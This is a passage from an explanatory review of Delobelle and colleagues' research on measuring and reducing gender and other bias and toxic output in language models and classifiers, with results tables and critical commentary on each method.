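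With only five models and one data point per model, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. Even a correlation of −0.80 could therefore be due to chance, and a real relation could easily go unnoticed. The experiment gives good reason not to rely on intrinsic scores, but it cannot rule out a connection.

Delobelle and colleagues advised researchers to avoid embedding-based metrics and to test for bias in downstream tasks, where a model can affect who gets a job or a loan. Their detailed advice is less strict. They recommend combining downstream tests with DisCo or LPBS and with a metric like Tan and Celis's, which uses embeddings, because that metric seemed to track at least one kind of extrinsic bias.

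### Does intrinsic bias predict extrinsic bias?

Other researchers had come to similar conclusions. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) compared hundreds of trained models and found no correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic metrics that held across tasks and languages. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Yang Trista Cao and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 models and found that the two kinds of metric did not necessarily correlate, even after correcting for mismatched metrics and noisy test data.

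Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple then reported what looks like the opposite in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024), finding correlations of at least 0.94 between intrinsic bias and bias under prompting. Delobelle was not an author, but two of the authors, Luca Zappella and Nicholas Apostoloff, also worked with him on the paper about toxic output.

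The Apple group tested Mistral, Falcon and two sizes of Llama 3, all generative models, on the WinoBias sentences. For intrinsic bias, they looked at which occupation the model picked when it continued the text. For extrinsic bias, they asked a multiple-choice question with the two occupations and "Unknown" as options, sometimes after three worked examples. They measured both as selection bias, which is how much more often the model picks an occupation when the sentence has a male pronoun than when it has a female one. If a model picks *carpenter* 70% of the time with "he" and 30% with "she" (invented figures), the selection bias is 40 points. The group calculated this for 40 occupations and correlated the intrinsic and extrinsic values within each model. In this table, the bias is the average absolute selection bias across all occupations.

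| Model | Intrinsic bias | Bias when prompted with examples | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9% | 25.7% | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0% | 11.2% | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5% | 27.1% | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1% | 29.2% | 0.98 |

The high correlations mean that the same occupations lean the same way before and after prompting. The amount of bias can still change, and it fell by about half in the larger Llama. The correlations also do not mean that intrinsic bias predicts which model will be more biased in use, since the smaller Llama has the most intrinsic bias of the four models but the second-least bias when prompted.

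*Biased Rulers* asked whether intrinsic scores predict differences between models, so the two results do not really conflict. Delobelle and colleagues also used masked models and fine-tuned them for some of the tests, which changes the weights, while prompting does not. The metrics they compared used different sentences, words and formulas. Mackraz and colleagues used the same sentences and the same measure on both sides of their comparison, which makes agreement much more likely. They argue that mismatched metrics may explain the earlier results, and *Biased Rulers* attributes part of its weak correlations to templates and embeddings. A good test would be to fine-tune the generative models and measure their selection bias before and after.

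*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the study, reports similar gender results for models without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. It also uses questions about people to examine other kinds of bias. The correlations were at least 0.98 for age, but as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation. The paper does not claim that intrinsic bias causes the bias under prompting.

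An intrinsic score is therefore still a poor guide for choosing between models. But someone who has already chosen a generative model and plans to prompt it can use an intrinsic test to see which occupations need checking.

Measuring the model's answers instead leaves some problems unsolved. In *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, Felkner, Lim and May (2025) compared probability scores with a test of whether a model wrongly infers one sentence from another, and found very low correlations between them. They recommend using both along with downstream tests. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (2025) examines ten models on two tasks that involve distributing limited resources. Common metrics, such as the average gap in performance between groups, did not reliably capture disparities in who received the resources. For example, if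 an employer interviews only the five highest-ranked applicants, two groups can have the same average score and still be very unequally represented among those five.

### Actionability

A metric can also be accurate and still be of little use. A reader cannot tell from the invented score of −2.08 for *nurse* who would be harmed, how badly, or what to change. In *Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom*, Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) call this missing quality actionability.

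Their example is a CV-ranking system that Amazon began developing in 2014. Amazon found that it ranked women lower and penalised CVs containing the word "women's". Because Amazon had these results, its developers could edit the program, and its management could abandon it when editing was not enough. Applicants and regulators did not have the results, so applicants could not withdraw their applications and regulators could not impose a penalty.

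The group derived a list of what a paper should provide so that others can act on its metric. They then searched a large archive of NLP papers, found 1,181 candidates, and kept 146 that proposed a new bias measure.

| What the paper should provide | Share of papers that do |
|---|---|
| The motivation for a new metric | 80% |
| An identifiable definition of the bias | 75% |
| The range of possible results | 82% |
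| The ideal result | 77% |
| The intended use | 53% |
| A discussion of reliability | 19% or 40% |

The last row has two figures because the paper's text counts 28 papers that discuss reliability, while its table adds up to 59. Either way, only a minority discuss it, which is worrying given that *Biased Rulers* showed how much changing a template can affect measured bias.

Some of the higher shares are also less encouraging than they look. Only about a third of the papers that name an ideal result discuss or explain it. In 24% of all papers, the researchers did not separate their definition of bias from how they measured it, and often just relied on an existing test such as WEAT. One team said it was concerned with racism, ageism and sexism, but ran WEAT tests about flowers, insects, musical instruments and weapons.

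Delobelle and colleagues recommend that developers of bias metrics explain why a new metric is needed and where it applies, connect its scores to actual harms, always test its reliability, and consider who will use the results. A score without upper or lower limits may help an engineer compare two versions of a model, but a regulator can do little with it. The group admits that a metric could meet all the criteria and still not be actionable. The review covers only what researchers wrote about their metrics, so it does not show whether the better-documented ones led to better decisions.

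### Stereotypes in sixteen languages

Most of the metrics above were made for English. SHADES, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues presented at the NAACL conference in 2025, covers 16 languages and contains 304 stereotypes from 20 regions. According to the publication list rankdblp, its 54 authors include Delobelle and Nikita Nangia, who had led the work on CrowS-Pairs. Delobelle's individual contribution is unknown.

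Speakers of the languages contributed stereotypes they knew, and annotators recorded the languages and regions in which each one is recognised. The team translated the stereotypes so that researchers can test the same statement in all the languages. Each stereotype also has a template in which researchers can swap social groups to see whether a model treats the statement as more plausible for one group than for another. The team tested base models and models tuned to follow instructions. Stereotypes showed up across models and languages, but much more strongly in some than in others. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) likewise describes multilingual research in general as showing no single pattern that holds for every language.

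Swapping the group in a sentence can require other changes. In "Working women can't be good mothers", changing *women* to *men* also requires changing *mothers* to *fathers*. If the model then gives the sentence a different probability, it is unclear which change is responsible. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) uses SHADES for a method that needs the group to come first and the rest of the sentence to stay the same. Of the 304 stereotypes, 194 meet these requirements in English and 158 in Chinese.

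### Auditing models from outside

Rankdblp also lists a 2026 preprint by David Hartmann, Lena Pohlmann, Lelia Hanslik, Noah Gießing, Berendt and Delobelle, but not its title. It is probably *Audit Me If You Can* (January 2026), which deals with fairness audits of "black-box" language models. Its reference list includes the actionability paper, with a note that Delobelle and Attanasio were joint first authors. Outsiders would not usually add that detail, but it does not prove who wrote *Audit Me If You Can*.

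In a black-box audit, the auditor can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Every query takes time and often costs money, so the preprint is about estimating fairness with fewer queries. An active auditor uses the answers so far to choose the next query, instead of drawing all queries at random. This fits the advice in *Biased Rulers* to examine what a model does in practice, and it can work for commercial models whose embeddings are secret.

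This approach may miss bias that does not show up in the outputs an auditor tests. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes an audit that manipulates a model's internal representations. This audit often found substantial bias where ordinary input–output tests found little, and a different set of input changes confirmed the risk. It requires full access to the model, which the companies that sell the largest models rarely give to outsiders.

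## Reducing bias and toxic output

Delobelle has also worked on several methods for reducing bias. One adds training examples to a classifier, another changes the predictions that a language model learns from, a third weakens neurons in a trained model, and the most recent builds assumptions about biased labels into training. A study of other researchers' methods, to which Delobelle contributed, found that a model can do well on a bias test while retaining the information that underlies the bias.

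### Fairness measures for classifiers

Researchers usually judge a classifier's fairness by comparing groups, as in the evaluation of RobBERT on book reviews. In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women would repay it. A classifier approves 50 men, 40 of whom would repay, and 30 women, 24 of whom would repay.

| Measure | What it compares | Men | Women |
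|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approvals among all applicants | 50% | 30% |
| Equal opportunity | Approvals among those who would repay | 80% | 80% |
| Equalized odds | The same, and approvals among those who would not repay | 80% and 20% | 80% and 9% |

This classifier satisfies equal opportunity perfectly. For demographic parity, the difference is 0.20 and the ratio is 0.60, well below the 0.80 that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses as a threshold in employment cases. A common objection to demographic parity is that the bank could reach that threshold by approving ten more women at random, including some who can't repay. Equal opportunity avoids this problem, but it requires knowing who would repay.

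### Ethical Adversaries

One way to make a neural network fairer is gradient reversal. The network makes its prediction from an internal representation of each person, while a second branch tries to guess the person's group, such as their race, from the same representation. Training minimizes

L = L(prediction) − λ L(group),

where each L on the right measures the errors of one branch. The network therefore benefits when its predictions are accurate and the guesses about the group are poor. The number λ sets the balance.

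Delobelle, Temple and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Adversaries*, found that this can make race easier to recover. They used data on 5,278 Black and white defendants from COMPAS, an American system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They measured how well a model could tell the two groups apart with the AUC, the probability that a random member of one group gets a higher score than a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The guessing branch reached only 0.44, so race seemed to have disappeared from the representation. But a new classifier trained on the same representation reached 0.92, compared with 0.71 for a network without any fairness goal. The network trained against the guessing branch had learned to hide race from that branch, but not from other classifiers.

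The group therefore added a second opponent, the "feeder", which creates new training examples. It trains a simpler model as a stand-in for the network. It then alters existing examples until the stand-in misclassifies them, and adds them to the training data with their original labels. The network trains again on the larger set, still with gradient reversal, and the process repeats. Accuracy on COMPAS was highest when the added examples amounted to 25% of the original training set.

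The group also tested the method on Adult, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and on German Credit. The protected attributes were gender and age. The table gives the difference between the groups for both fairness measures, so lower values are fairer.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | None | 71.5% | 0.466 | 0.449 |
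| COMPAS | Gradient reversal | 56.7% | 0.057 | 0.114 |
| COMPAS | Ethical Adversaries | 79.4% | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Adult | None | 83.9% | 0.173 | 0.096 |
| Adult | Gradient reversal | 61.2% | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Adult | Ethical Adversaries | 81.4% | 0.031 | 0.179 |
| German Credit | None | 70.5% | 0.018 | 0.198 |
| German Credit | Gradient reversal | 71.0% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| German Credit | Ethical Adversaries | 73.0% | 0.006 | 0.175 |

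The COMPAS result is impressive because accuracy and both fairness measures improve together. On Adult, demographic parity improves but equal opportunity gets worse. The gap in demographic parity narrowed mostly because the model predicted a high income for a smaller share of men. According to the ratios in the paper, that share fell from about 25% to 14%, while the share of women rose only from 7% to 11%.

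The German Credit dataset covers only 1,000 people, 70% of whom have good credit, so a model can reach about 70% accuracy by predicting good credit for everyone. Such a model is perfectly fair on both measures but useless, and the scores for gradient reversal match it. Ethical Adversaries reaches 73%, but with a margin of error of about six points, this is not clearly better than 70%.

A later comparison, *FairNeuron* (2022), reports weaker results for the method on COMPAS, with an accuracy of 75.9% and a difference of 0.095 on both fairness measures. The method still beats FairNeuron's untreated network on accuracy (62.1%) and demographic parity (0.341), but only matches it on equal opportunity. FairNeuron's figures for Adult match the original paper to the third decimal, so they were probably copied from it rather than independently tested.

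### FairDistillation

One remedy for intrinsic bias in a language model is counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which adds a copy of each training sentence with the gendered words swapped, such as "She is a doctor" for "He is a doctor". The developer then has to retrain the model on the enlarged dataset. In *FairDistillation*, Delobelle and Berendt (2022) instead corrected the bias during distillation, which needs far less computation.

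The method imposes a rule on the teacher's predictions:

P(he | sentence) = P(she | sentence).

If the teacher gives "he" a probability of 0.5 and "she" 0.1, the program replaces both with their average, 0.3, and leaves the probabilities of all other words unchanged. The student, which has half as many layers, learns to imitate these altered predictions. It starts from random weights so that it does not inherit the teacher's associations. It also learns to predict hidden words in the original text, without any correction.

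The rule ignores context, so it treats "he" and "she" as equally likely even when the sentence makes clear that the person is a woman. It also works only for words that are single tokens, which excludes many names. Delobelle and Berendt tried writing more complex rules in ProbLog, a programming language that combines logic with probability, but this often took more than half a second per training example.

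They tested the method with BERT as the teacher in English and RobBERT as the teacher in Dutch. They measured stereotyping with LPBS and a modified DisCo, which are both zero if the model treats the genders alike.

| Language | Model | LPBS | DisCo | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | BERT | 1.16 | −0.48 | 93.5% |
| English | Ordinary distillation | −0.27 | −0.55 | 92.8% |
| English | FairDistillation | −0.16 | 0.25 | 85.5% |
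| Dutch | RobBERT | 1.13 | −0.29 | 94.4% |
| Dutch | Ordinary distillation | −0.45 | −0.41 | 92.5% |
| Dutch | FairDistillation | 1.14 | −0.08 | 92.1% |

In English, ordinary distillation accounts for most of the improvement in LPBS, as it did for RobBERTje. In Dutch, FairDistillation did not change LPBS, but the model ranked the female pronoun above the male one for 15 professions instead of one. Delobelle and Berendt explain that LPBS corrects for a model's general preference for "he", which is what their method reduces. They consider the remaining link between pronouns and professions acceptable in Dutch, where some job titles have a gender.

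That explanation is incomplete, because a student that followed the rule in every sentence would also have no link between pronouns and professions. The uncorrected hidden-word training probably restores that link, and a version without that training would show whether it does.

The Dutch model performed about as well as an ordinary distilled model on all four tasks. Performance fell more in English. Accuracy on film reviews dropped by eight points, partly because there were fewer examples for fine-tuning, according to the paper, and the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 51.3 with ordinary distillation to 38.5. In a brief test in French, LPBS went from 1.99 to −0.85 and DisCo from −1.15 to 0.04, but neither researcher was a native speaker, and they did not consider it a full evaluation.

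### Removing bias or hiding it

LPBS and DisCo are intrinsic metrics, and Delobelle's own work had shown that such metrics often disagree. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, therefore examined what remains in a model after treatment. They tested CDA and two other methods on BERT and ALBERT, a related model. Context-debias retrains a model so that the embeddings of stereotyped words like *nurse* are at right angles to those of gendered words like *she*. Sent-debias leaves the model alone and corrects its finished embeddings. It finds the directions *v* that separate male from female sentences and subtracts them from each embedding *h*:

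h′ = h − Σ ⟨h, v⟩ v.

The group then built a probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish the embeddings of female words (*she*, *woman*) from those of male words (*he*, *man*). They applied it to words such as *nurse* and *engineer*, taken from sentences without gendered words. If the embeddings contain no stereotype, its predictions should match the stereotypical gender only half the time. They also recorded the probe's confidence, measured as the average distance of its probabilities from 0.5.

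These are the results for the large version of BERT. The last two columns come from BiasInBios, the test on biographies. Counterfactual change is how much a classifier's predictions shift when the gendered words are swapped. Lower is better for every measure except probe accuracy, where 50% is ideal.

| Method | SEAT | LPBS | Probe accuracy | Probe confidence | Equal opportunity | Counterfactual change |
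|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.675 | 1.301 | 78% | 0.20 | 0.135 | 0.051 |
| Context-debias | 0.260 | 1.650 | 62% | 0.16 | 0.140 | 0.051 |
| Sent-debias | 1.675 | 0.514 | 76% | 0.02 | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| CDA | 1.148 | 0.409 | 75% | 0.16 | 0.132 | 0.047 |

Someone would choose Context-debias based on SEAT alone but reject it based on LPBS alone. With Sent-debias, the probe's confidence is barely above chance, but its accuracy is almost as high as with the untreated model. The gender signal is much weaker but still present, and a classifier trained on these embeddings can learn to amplify it.

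None of the methods noticeably changed equal opportunity in the biographies, where the margins of error are 0.02 to 0.03. Sent-debias made predictions less sensitive to swapped words, both in the biographies and in a second task, detecting toxic comments. But in the second task, the equal opportunity difference rose from 0.044 to 0.074. Tokpo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods consistently reduces extrinsic bias on its own.

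Changing the data for the final task was more effective. When the group added gender-swapped copies of the biographies, counterfactual change fell from 0.051 to 0.008 even with untreated BERT, with almost no loss of accuracy. Equal opportunity improved only to 0.122, a change within the margin of error. The group recommends combining both kinds of treatment.

The study did not include FairDistillation, but its results are a reason for caution. CDA, the method most similar to FairDistillation of the three tested, left the probe almost as accurate as before in BERT but reduced its accuracy from 83% to 63% in ALBERT. FairDistillation equalizes the probabilities of two pronouns and does not directly change the embedding of *nurse*. Its downstream tests measured accuracy, not differences between groups. It may therefore make a model's word predictions less stereotyped without making a classifier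 built on that model any fairer. Delobelle and Berendt warned against using their method as a "rubber stamp".

### Whispering Experts

Generative models can also produce insults and other toxic text. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) reduced such text by weakening the neurons most closely associated with toxicity. Suau and Delobelle are equal first authors, and the paper lists both Apple and KU Leuven as Delobelle's affiliations.

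The group gave each model 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments and recorded each neuron's highest activation in each comment. They then calculated the neuron's AUC, here the probability that a random toxic comment activates it more than a random harmless one. Their method, AURA, multiplies the output of every neuron with an AUC above 0.5 by

α = 1 − 2(AUC − 0.5).

A neuron with an AUC of 0.8 has a factor of 1 − 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.4, so an activation of 3 becomes 1.2. A neuron with an AUC of 0.55 keeps 90% of its activation, and one that detected toxicity perfectly would keep none. The neurons that best detected toxicity in the models had factors between about 0.2 and 0.3. Developers can build the factors into the model's weights, so running the modified model takes no extra computation.

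The gradual weakening matters because when the group instead set all the neurons above 0.5 to zero in MPT-7B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6 to over 1,000. Weakening randomly chosen neurons also made the text worse but hardly changed toxicity, which suggests that the method selects relevant neurons.

To measure toxicity, the group had the models generate 25 continuations for each of 5,000 prompts and calculated the share of prompts for which an automatic classifier labelled at least one continuation toxic.

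| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 38.2% | 28.9% | 29.07 | 28.11 |
| Falcon-7B | 38.2% | 18.0% | 9.00 | 9.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 39.5% | 24.3% | 7.39 | 7.63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 37.9% | 21.8% | 5.98 | 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.0% | 17.3% | 6.24 | 6.96 |

The classifier's scores are close to those of Perspective API, a Google tool that raises many false alarms and reacts strongly to swear words and terms for social groups. The group therefore also asked people to compare continuations. The raters found AURA's text less toxic in 35% of cases and the original model's less toxic in 14%, with no difference in the rest. But they found AURA's text less coherent in 32% of cases and more coherent in 14%. For Llama 2, it was less coherent in half of cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia is a poor measure of this loss of coherence.

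Falcon-7B also got worse at factual questions, with its score on a trivia test falling from 38.2% to 22.7%. This was partly because the test requires an exact match, and the treated model would answer "The Orioles come from Baltimore" instead of "Baltimore". When the group also accepted longer answers that contained the original model's answer, the drop was still about nine points.

AURA also counteracted most prompts for toxic text, roughly halving toxicity on average. It had little effect on prompts for the words of a "combative, unethical, and foolish" person, probably because the comments used to select neurons did not cover those traits. On Llama 2 and Mistral, setting a carefully chosen number of neurons to zero reduced toxicity more than AURA, with slightly lower perplexity. This method requires a search for the right number in each model, and it lowered Llama 2's performance on general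 reasoning tests by about four points.

In *Redefining Experts*, Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) criticise methods that act on single neurons as unstable and harmful to a model's language ability. They found that features combined across a whole layer indicate toxicity more reliably, and they object that earlier work does not distinguish detecting toxicity from producing it. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, most neurons have an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.55. This is less of a problem for AURA than for methods that silence neurons completely, because AURA barely changes neurons with such low scores. The objection about detection is more serious, though the test with random neurons partly addresses it.

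The summary reports that their own method, EigenShift, reduces Llama 2's toxicity by 58% and increases perplexity by 3.62. In Suau and colleagues' tests, AURA reduced it by 42% and increased perplexity by 1.98. If the two sets of tests are comparable, EigenShift removes more toxicity but also reduces fluency more. Apple researchers have since developed *LinEAS*, which learns through training how to adjust activations instead of calculating a fixed factor for each neuron.

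### ProbLog4Fairness

Equal opportunity is little help when the labels are biased, for example because loan officers rejected people who would have repaid. ProbLog4Fairness, by Adriaensen and colleagues, lets developers write down how they think the labels became biased. It again uses ProbLog, but in a version that works with neural networks.

Suppose that annotators wrongly label 20% of the qualified applicants from group A as unqualified and make no other mistakes. A simplified program for this is:

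```
h(X) :: qualified(X).
0.2 :: overlooked(X) :- group_a(X).
labelled_qualified(X) :- qualified(X), \+ overlooked(X).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and `\+` means "not". In the first line, a neural network *h* estimates the probability that applicant X is qualified. The second line gives members of group A a 20% chance of being overlooked, and the third states that an applicant gets the label "qualified" if they are qualified and not overlooked. For group A, the program therefore predicts

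P(labelled qualified) = 0.8 × h(X).

If half of many group A applicants with similar records are qualified, but the annotators label only 40% as qualified, an ordinary classifier learns to output 0.4. With the program, training compares the labels with 0.8 × h(X), and the best fit is h(X) = 0.5, the true share. An applicant labeled "unqualified" still has a probability of (0.5 × 0.2) / 0.6, or one in six, of being qualified. After training, the developer can drop the program and use the network alone.

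Training cannot determine the 20%, because the biased labels fit a network output of 0.5 with 20% of qualified members overlooked just as well as an output of 0.4 with nobody overlooked. A developer who assumed 40% would get an output of about 0.67, which is too high. Adriaensen and colleagues suggest estimating the rate from existing research or a small sample with correct labels. They calculate that 184 truly qualified members of the group are enough to estimate it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. In this example, an error of up to 10 points would put the network's output between 0.44 and 0.57.

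In tests on artificial data, the method performed almost as well as a classifier trained on unbiased labels, provided the assumed rate was right. Small errors in the rate did little harm. When the two groups really differed, the method preserved that difference, while the competing methods forced it to zero.

The group also used real data on 856 students, whose exam results were known. In an earlier study, researchers had primed people in a way that biased them against male students, then asked them to predict who would pass. Trained on those predictions, ProbLog4Fairness matched the actual results better than the competing methods, though not as well as a classifier trained on the results themselves. Simpler programs, such as one that ruled out mistakes in a student's favour, did better than the full one, possibly because only 149 students had failed, too few to estimate every error rate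 well. When the group instead scored the methods against the biased predictions, which may be the only labels available outside research, the competing methods seemed better.

The group had correct labels for setting the error rates in both this test and the one on images. The image test used photographs of celebrities, labelled for whether the mouth is slightly open. Training on corrected labels improved the F1 score by about 10% over training on the original ones. ProbLog4Fairness achieved part of that gain when it trained on the original labels, with error rates estimated from the corrected ones. The labelling errors were related to whether the person was smiling or had high cheekbones and whether the picture was blurry. A program that accounted for all three did much better than programs that accounted for only one, so a developer who overlooks a source of bias can expect some of the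 bias to remain.
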